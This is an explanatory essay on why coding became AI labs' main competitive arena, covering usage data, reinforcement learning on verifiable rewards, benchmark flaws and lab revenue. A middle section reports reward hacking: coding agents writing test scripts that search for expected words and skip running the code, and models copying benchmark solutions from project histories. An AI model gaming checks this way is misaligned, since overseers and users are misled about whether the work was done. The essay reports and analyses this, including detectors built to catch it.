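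Researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz report that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November. OpenRouter's users are mostly people who connect their own software to models, and the sample includes only those who agreed to share data in return for a discount. The researchers never saw the prompts and relied on labels from an automatic classifier that reads up to the first 1,000 characters. They say consistent labels became available only in May, so the later figure is more trustworthy than the growth rate.

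Coding's share also looks larger when measured in tokens than in requests, because programming prompts are on average three to four times as long as general ones and routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens. At that ratio, a category with half of all tokens would have only 20% to 25% of the requests. The ChatGPT study counted messages, so a request for a recipe counted as much as a request to fix a program, however much work each took.

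*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured both people and tokens, which helps explain how all these figures can be right. It compared Codex with ChatGPT among OpenAI's customers and staff over the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, but it wrote 16.5% of that group's output tokens. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% had used Codex, and it wrote 63.3% of the output tokens.

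The gap is just as wide within a single profession. Codex produced 26.8% of the tokens for the average engineer with a business account, but 88.3% of the tokens for all such engineers together, because the engineers who used it used it heavily. These figures include work on documents and data analysis as well as coding, though software tasks were the largest part of Codex use in every group. Among OpenAI's own staff the token share was 99.8%, but they have no usage limits and the company trained them to work this way, so other firms may never reach that level.

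A small group of heavy users can therefore account for a large share of the computing work that a lab sells. The Information's account of ChatGPT as a business that programmers helped to build is also consistent with a study in which 4.2% of messages involved programming, since the people who send the most messages may not be the ones who pay the most.

### Where coding was the leading axis

By the spring of 2026, coding was the main area in which AI labs competed for developers and the businesses that employ them. Labs routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced models, and OpenAI had reorganised its priorities because it was losing business customers to a company known for coding. Two of the largest labs had also offered billions as they competed for the leaders of a small code-editor company.

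The labs turned to coding at different times, and as a group they had not organised themselves around it by the end of 2025. Anthropic was already giving real-world coding priority over mathematics and programming contests in February 2025. OpenAI built coding products and tried to buy others that spring, but it also ran a video app, a browser and shopping features, and didn't rank coding above those other products until March 2026. Google's purchase of talent in July 2025 shows serious interest in coding, but its most effective challenge to OpenAI that year was a general model, and it didn't put coding agents at the centre of its developer conference until 2026.

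Coding did not lead competition in the consumer market. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT. On individual accounts, practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the main uses in mid-2026. The fastest-growing use was multimedia, which reached 7.8% of messages after the release of Images 2.0. To win those users, labs had to compete on price and on the quality of their answers and pictures. Labs also competed on mathematics, which OpenAI had featured prominently when it launched o1.

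Coding was a large market for the companies that made open-weight models, but it wasn't their largest, at least on OpenRouter. Across all open-weight models on that platform, roleplay took about 52% of tokens and programming took between 15% and 20%.

By mid-2026, it was getting harder to say what counted as "coding", even in the business market. Knowledge workers who weren't developers made up about 20% of Codex's weekly users. They used it for things such as reports and spreadsheets, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

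## The explanation from automatic checking

Some people attribute coding's lead to cheap automatic checking. They argue that running code provides exactly the kind of score that reinforcement learning needs. On their view, once labs had learned to use that score, models were bound to improve faster at programming than at work that a human has to judge, and the labs competed where their models were improving.

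### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei bases his argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* on the fact that many tasks are much harder to do than to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test.

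Code isn't always easy to check. Wei points out that following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. But once someone has written tests that cover a task well, a computer can quickly check any number of solutions against them.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He gives five conditions:

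1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The scores can rank solutions from better to worse.

Pass-fail tests for a program don't meet the fifth condition, though Wei notes that averaging over many examples makes up for this. Contract drafting meets the conditions far less well, because lawyers disagree about what makes a contract good, an expert needs time to read each one, and a flaw may be discovered only in a dispute years later.

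OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that a model can practise a task if it can start again from scratch, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Fixing a bug in a project that has tests meets all three requirements. On other tasks, improvement depends on imitating human examples or on abilities learned elsewhere carrying over. Karpathy thinks this difference is why AI progress is so uneven.

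In a review of 2025 that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that training against verifiable rewards (scores that a program computes without a human judge) improved models so much per dollar that labs gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. If he is right, a lab with a fixed budget had an economic reason to favour checkable work, regardless of customer demand.

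Wei offers limited evidence for the law. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that don't meet his first four conditions struggle to become popular, so there are few benchmarks of hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The details of the training method provide stronger evidence for the law.

### The training loop

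The published coding systems mostly describe a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Applied to the `kernS` bug in SymPy, it would work like this:

1. The training program gives the model the text of the issue and a fresh copy of the project, and has it make several separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
2. It runs the project's tests on each finished patch.
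3. It gives the attempt a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
4. It compares each reward with the rewards of the other attempts in the group.
5. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, then moves on to other issues.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of 8 to 16 attempts per issue, with each attempt typically taking 15 to 50 actions.

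The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage. For attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) cover all the rewards in the group. Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

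| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and failures therefore change the model more than routine ones. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs have to avoid dividing by it. The computing power used on such a group provides no information about which attempts to favor.

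The advantage then feeds into the quantity that training tries to increase. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a paper from Meta whose first author is Yuxiang Wei, write it as the average over many issues of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here *G* is the size of the group, and $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model would produce attempt *i*, divided by the probability under the model that produced it. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. The clip function keeps each update small. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a good attempt more than 20% likelier doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

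Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training encourages a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the step that found the bug. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they turn up more often in successes. The time it takes to score each attempt is therefore decisive. Wei and colleagues trained for 1,600 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 819,000 attempts. If a person had spent ten minutes judging each one, the scoring alone would have taken about 68 years of full-time work.

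The arithmetic of groups may also help explain why coding took off when it did, because this kind of practice works much better once a model can already do a fair share of the job. If a model had a 2% chance of fixing each issue, roughly Claude 2's rate on SWE-bench in 2023, about 85% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success. At 33%, the rate of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the easier SWE-bench Verified, only about 4% would. Real issues vary in difficulty, and some are hopeless for any given model, so training may start with the easy ones.

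### Turning GitHub into training tasks

To run the loop, a lab needs training environments, each with a task, a place to attempt it and an automatic way to score the attempt. GitHub supplies the raw material for free. A pull request that fixed a reported issue often comes with a description of the problem, a working solution and new tests. But every project needs its own versions of compilers, libraries and other tools before its tests will run.

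The largest published effort is *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, dropped those that had no tests or changed too much, prioritized those linked to an issue, and ended up with about a million candidates.

For each candidate, a language model then separates the test changes from the fix. A coding agent installs what the project needs and writes a short script that runs the relevant tests, or new ones if the originals are hard to run by themselves. The agent has one tool that applies the human fix and another that removes it. The script must fail on the broken code and succeed on the repaired code. If it doesn't, the agent gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, for up to about 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to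 94%.

The result was 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 projects, about 350 times as many tasks as the original SWE-bench, though only about one pull request in 41 made it through. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 100,000 tasks from six million pull requests, using separate agents to set up the environment, create the tests and describe the problem. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

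Developers can also manufacture tasks. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes earlier projects that planted bugs in working code, which lets one environment yield many tasks. But these bugs may not resemble the ones programmers really make.

This work complicates the claim that coding led because checking was cheap. In February 2025, Wei and colleagues considered it difficult to run tests on real projects because of the cost and the shortage of working environments, so they used a different reward. A year later, Alibaba had trained a special model for the purpose and was running each build on its own cloud machine. Checking became cheap at scale partly because companies had decided that coding was worth the investment. At the outset, coding differed from contract law in having a huge public archive of problems with solutions and tests attached.

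### Results from published systems

*SWE-RL* gives the clearest comparison of a model before and after training. The Meta team trained Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, on issues and fixes from public projects, excluding every project in SWE-bench. If the model's edit was in the wrong format, the reward was −1. Otherwise, a standard Python function compared the text of the patch with that of the human fix, without running either, and returned a similarity between 0 and 1 as the reward.

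The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified when each model was given the right files and had only to write the repair.

| Version of the model | Edits in the correct format | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original, single answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original, majority vote of 20 | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

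The jump from 5.4% to 34.8% overstates how much the model learned about repairing software, because the original model usually failed only because its output was in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on examples also fixed the format, and the fine-tuned model scored 29.6%. Against that fairer baseline, reinforcement learning gained about five points. Wei and colleagues' headline result of 41.0% came from a fuller system that wrote 500 patches for every issue and used tests to choose one.

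In a second experiment in the paper, the team gave a reward of 1 only for a patch identical to the human one. Two programmers seldom write exactly the same fix, so the average reward stayed near zero to the end of training. With success so rare, the model improved more slowly.

Rewarding similarity to a human answer isn't specific to code, since a lab could score translations or contracts the same way as long as it had good examples. Running tests can also identify a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference. Wei and colleagues list their own method's inability to do this as a limitation.

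*SWE-Universe* trained a model by reinforcement learning in environments that run code, which raised its score from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The Qwen team also used the method for its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, though the rest of the model's training also contributed to that score. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes a smaller Qwen model, also presents large-scale training on executable tasks as its central advance.

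These results show that the method works, but most of them come from companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Anthropic has published no comparable figures, and OpenAI has described the training of codex-1 only in general terms. Wei and colleagues called their method the first reinforcement learning approach for real-world software engineering, but it appeared eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Automatic checking can therefore explain the shift among developers in 2024 only if Anthropic was already doing something similar in private, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

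### Passing the tests without doing the work

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the scoring method without doing the intended task. Nothing in the training loop prevents it. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight pass the tests, one by repairing the bug and the other by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so the model becomes more likely to do either.

Coding agents look for such shortcuts. When the Qwen team asked agents to write scripts that could tell broken code from repaired code, some of the scripts searched the source files for words from the human fix instead of running the code. Such a script correctly distinguishes the two versions it was built on, but it would reward any later patch that contained the expected words, even one that crashed.

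Chen and colleagues measured how common this was on 320 pull requests. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that separated the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but the figure fell to 77.8% after a detector removed the scripts that cheated. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.6% to 75.6%, so around a tenth of the two models' apparent successes came from cheating. Environments can also fail without any cheating. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests.

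Models have also cheated on benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A patch can also pass the tests honestly and still be one that no project would want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how often this happens. (A PR is a pull request, and merging one means accepting it into the project.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which patches came from people. The projects had accepted all 47 human fixes at the time, but the maintainers would have merged only 68%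 of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were merged 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even after this correction, maintainers would have accepted only about half of the patches that passed the tests. The average gap between the benchmark score and the merge rate was 24 percentage points. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening over time, but these disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best available when they were released.

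METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one try and couldn't respond to criticism, as human contributors normally can, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the unaided first try is still the relevant measure for the explanation from automatic checking, because the training loop scores that try.

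The study also contains evidence that labs competed on more than passing tests. Of the 95 issues, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and passed the tests on nearly the same number of issues. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing can't have taught a model to prefer the cleaner of two working patches. Anthropic must have improved code quality some other way, such as with human preferences, a model acting as judge, or better examples to imitate.

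### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one task from the Python tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. In a task from SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs and its tests checked all three, but the model received a description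 of only one.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had already struggled with, and it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. These samples differ in size and selection, so the true rate remains uncertain, but even 5% is more than the gap between the leading models.

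The other problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about the tasks, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the programmer's comment beside it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the issue, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included it and the later version of Django it came from.

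OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix, and the model may have passed others from memory or by a lucky guess.

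Faults like these probably do less harm in training than in benchmark rankings. If a test is so strict that all eight attempts fail, the group has no effect on the model and the lab only wastes some computing power. The damage comes from tests that some attempts pass for the wrong reasons. Suppose seven attempts contain sound fixes but fail because they use the wrong function name, while the eighth guesses the right one. The guess gets +2.65 and each sound fix gets −0.38. Training on many such tasks will make a model good at guessing what test-writers had in mind.

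### Better tests and model graders

Defenders of the explanation reply that tests can be repaired, and that AI models make the repairs cheaper. The Qwen team's cheating detector is a language model that reads each script as the agent submits it and sends the agent back to work if the script doesn't run the code. OpenAI used a similar approach to audit SWE-bench Pro, where agents inspected the suspect tasks and ran their tests before a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI says finding such flaws at this scale was too expensive or impractical until recently.

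A model can also grade the patches themselves. *R2E-Gym* (2025) combined graders that run tests with graders that only read the attempt, and found that each had strengths the other lacked. Using both to choose among several candidate patches brought its system to 51% on SWE-bench Verified, then a record for open-weight models. The same combination could in principle provide a training reward. The tests would check whether the code works, and the model would judge whether a maintainer would want it.

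Such graders also make mistakes. The model the Qwen team built to judge the quality of its training tasks agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the finished collection still contains vague descriptions and tests that don't match them. A model in training may also learn to get high scores from a model grader without doing the task well, just as it does with a weak test.

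The reply weakens the explanation it defends. If labs need a model's judgement to tell good code from bad, coding differs less from other work, because a model can grade a contract or a lesson plan too. *GLM-5* already describes training a model to make slides, with a program that renders each slide and checks its layout. Coding keeps an advantage because a grader can discard patches that fail to run and judge only the rest, while no comparable test filters out contracts that won't hold up in court. But this advantage is a matter of degree and will probably shrink as graders improve.

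Being easy to check also doesn't guarantee that a lab will train on a task. In April 2026, Karpathy said that labs build more environments for abilities with greater economic value, such as code (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He added that many other tasks could be checked automatically but are left out of training because they aren't useful enough. In a post from the same month, which Willison quotes, he attributed the dramatic progress of coding agents partly to tests, which provide an explicit reward. He also wrote that coding is worth much more to business customers, so the largest share of a lab's staff works on improving it.

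## The explanation from developer revenue

Karpathy's remark about business customers points to a second explanation, that labs competed over coding because it brought in revenue. Employers already pay programmers high salaries, so a tool that does part of the job can seem cheap by comparison even at a high price. Labs can also sell employers far more with an agent than with a chatbot. On this view, a lab that neglected coding would lose the income it needs for its next model.

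### Why an agent costs more than a chat

Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. (Anthropic's pricing documentation implies the same input price, since it lists $0.20 per million as 5% of the standard rate.) At these prices, a chat with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs $0.018, of which $0.008 is for input and $0.010 for output. An agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 while fixing a bug uses $8 of input and $1 of output, for a total of $9, or 500 times the cost of the chat.

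An agent can read 2 million tokens while fixing a bug, usually far more than the code involved, because it rereads its history at every call. Suppose the first prompt has 11,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, of which the model writes 1,250 and the rest is output from commands. By the 40th call, the prompt has grown to 89,000 tokens. The 40 prompts add up to 2 million tokens, but only 89,000 of those were new. With 80 calls, the total would be 7.2 million, so longer jobs cost disproportionately more.

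Caching removes most of this cost. The lab stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less when a later call reuses it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on Opus 5.5, 5% of that price each time a call reuses it.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 89,000 | $0.36 | $0.45 |
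| Reread input | 1,911,000 | $7.64 | $0.38 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | | $9.00 | $1.83 |

The lower total assumes that each call comes within five minutes of the last. If a test suite runs longer than that, the next call may include another charge for storing the history. But even with perfect caching, the bug fix costs about 100 times as much as the chat. Vals AI's average of $1.29 for a SWE-bench task, measured on the older Opus 5, is in the same range.

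### From flat fees to metered bills

In May, Willison (2026) argued in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding agents had finally given the labs a product people would pay enough for. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only 50 million paid for a consumer subscription. Willison estimated that at $10 to $20 a month, a lab would need one to two billion subscribers for four years to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure. He thought companies would pay $200 a month for each person using an agent, and at that price about 104 million users would be enough.

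Over 30 days, Willison used tokens worth $1,199.79 in Claude Code and $980.37 in Codex at list prices, while paying $200 for two subscriptions. He found that large companies didn't get similar discounts, as he had assumed they did. Anthropic's Enterprise plan had switched to $20 per seat plus list prices for all usage, a change the company dated to November 2025. OpenAI moved Codex to token-based pricing in April 2026.

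The labs also raised prices that month. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, by Willison's estimate, because it split the same text into more tokens.

In April, Claude Code disappeared from the $20 plan for some individual subscribers, and after a backlash Anthropic described the change as a limited test. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) noted that demand hadn't slowed, even as Anthropic pushed business customers towards paying by usage.

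### From Cursor and Copilot to Claude Code

Anthropic first earned much of its coding revenue through other companies' products. In July 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, citing The Information, named Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. A month later, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together contributed about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue. Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of nearly $400 million, a figure that had doubled within weeks.

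Claude Code's revenue is a poor measure of what Anthropic earned from coding. By August 2025 the company's annualized revenue had reached $5 billion, and Claude Code made up about 8% of it. Adding revenue from Cursor and Copilot brings the coding total to roughly $1.6 billion, or about a third, which still leaves out smaller toolmakers and programmers who used the chatbot. Some of Claude Code's revenue also came from work other than coding, since users can have it write documents or analyse data.

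The revenue run-rate of Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reported that the company's total run-rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion some four months later. Claude Code therefore made up somewhere between 8% and 28% of the total in February. Willison interpreted this growth as a sign that the labs had found more money in selling directly to businesses than through middlemen.

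OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $24 billion when Anthropic's reached $30 billion. By August, OpenAI's was $40 billion, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The two companies may calculate their run-rates differently, but a $25 billion gap is hard to explain by accounting alone. OpenAI owned the world's most popular chatbot and had still fallen behind a company best known for coding, which is the best evidence that consumer popularity wasn't the main source of revenue.

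### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, appeared on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added results through September. In the first nine months of the year, usage charges came to $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

A small group of customers brought in most of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, these customers spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, averaging roughly $230 each. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times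 as much as they had a year earlier.

None of these figures isolates coding. A law firm that summarises contracts through the API pays usage charges, while a freelance programmer may pay only a subscription. *Anthropic's IPO* (Sacra and Lorica, 2026) breaks revenue down by customer spending and sales channel but gives no share for coding. Some of the usage revenue came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules, and the company estimated that such customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think many of them were querying Claude on a huge scale to train other models.

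One comparison suggests that programmers are worth much more to Anthropic than other office workers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. Willison's Claude Code usage would have cost 16 times as much at the prices businesses pay. He is one keen programmer, so the average gap is probably smaller.

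Anthropic's usage studies also support this, since coding made up 44% of API traffic in an earlier edition. Coding was probably Anthropic's largest source of revenue, but the published figures don't show that it brought in more than half of the total.

### Few buyers and one use

In 2025 VentureBeat warned that Anthropic depended too much on two buyers, and that dependence has since eased. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's five largest customers together provided about 25% of revenue, and none provided more than 10%. Their combined share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies that it had fallen from nearly 30% in the first half of the year.

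Revenue still comes disproportionately from big spenders. Ramp's data suggest that the top 1% of business customers provide 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *Top 1% of customers generate 80% of enterprise revenue* (2026). Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said revenue is not as concentrated in any other kind of software the company tracks. This concentration is compatible with the filing, because 1% of a very large customer base can be thousands of companies.

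Depending on one use is a separate risk from depending on a few customers. If 10,000 unrelated companies all bought Claude to write software, losing any one of them would hardly matter, but a rival with a better coding model could tempt them all at once. A lab that sold only to three banks, each using its models for software, contracts and customer service, would be less exposed to that rival but would lose much more revenue if one customer left.

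PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) identifies Claude Code, rather than a lead on benchmarks, as Anthropic's main protection against competitors. If so, the company has a strong reason to stay ahead in coding however many customers it has. It also has to keep releasing better models, because those launched in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica. A lab that gets ahead in coding therefore has only a few months to profit from its lead before customers switch to newer models.

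### Surveys by an investor

PitchBook also credits Anthropic with 54% of the business market for coding models. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the same figure appears in a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. An earlier Menlo survey, of 150 technical leaders, put Anthropic at 42% and OpenAI at 21%. Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic looking strong, and its choice of respondents could skew the results even if they all answered honestly.

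Sources that don't share Menlo's interest also show Anthropic ahead. Ramp's billing data showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, and Anthropic took most of the programming spending on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. Menlo's percentages may be too high, but the explanation from revenue doesn't depend on them. It depends on how large the coding market is compared with other uses of AI, which a company's share of that market doesn't show.

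### Computing costs

High revenue is less impressive if a lab spends all of it on computing power. In early 2025, according to Lorica, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. The table shows how that changed in 2026. The figures are Sacra's, except that the first quarter's costs and operating result are calculated from half-year totals.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
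|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Computing costs in the table include training new models as well as serving customers. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to the $5 billion it spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

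Anthropic's long-term position is riskier. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its customers have made no comparable commitment. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

These costs would weaken the explanation if another product offered a better return. Chatbots also need computing power, and most of their users pay nothing. The published accounts cover the whole company, so outsiders can't calculate the margin on coding alone. But large spending commitments make fast-growing revenue more urgent, and companies already giving work to agents were an obvious source of it.

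Some coding revenue may come from selling below cost. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI usage as still partly subsidised. Willison looks like an example, since he paid $200 for tokens with a list price of about $2,180. But list prices aren't the labs' costs, so his subscriptions didn't necessarily lose them money. All subscriptions together also make up only a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

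### Customers' alarm at their bills

By spring 2026 some of the heaviest users were complaining about cost. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its AI budget for the year within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said Claude Code accounted for 25% of commits (saved sets of code changes), but he couldn't yet connect this to a similar increase in useful features. Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences, officially so that its engineers would use its own tool. The Verge's Tom Warren reported that saving money was also a motive.

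Other evidence of a backlash is broader but weaker. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, but the story rests on that one second-hand account. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* also cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%. The survey wasn't limited to coding.

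Willison thinks these complaints support his argument. He says the best pricing advice he ever heard was that a customer should "suck air through their teeth and then say yes". That fits Uber, which overspent because its engineers wanted the tool, better than Microsoft, which was cancelling licences. The complaints do show that employers were paying before they knew what they were getting, so some of the early revenue was closer to spending on an expensive trial than to settled demand.

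Even so, total spending kept rising. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, after the complaints had become public, though its quarterly growth rate fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing Claude models and stronger competition, with a possible seasonal effect. OpenAI's run-rate rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, helped by GPT 5.6, according to a Financial Times report that Willison summarises. This suggests that bills were not the main cause of Anthropic's slowdown, since they should have reduced OpenAI's income too.

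### Price cuts and cheaper rivals

OpenAI tried to win customers on price when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4 cost about seven times as much per token as GPT-5 for some tasks, and VentureBeat thought Anthropic's customers might leave quickly. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $5 billion to about $9 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic later cut its own prices. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. At that discount, a customer has to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. List prices overstate the cuts somewhat, because newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones, according to AllMind.

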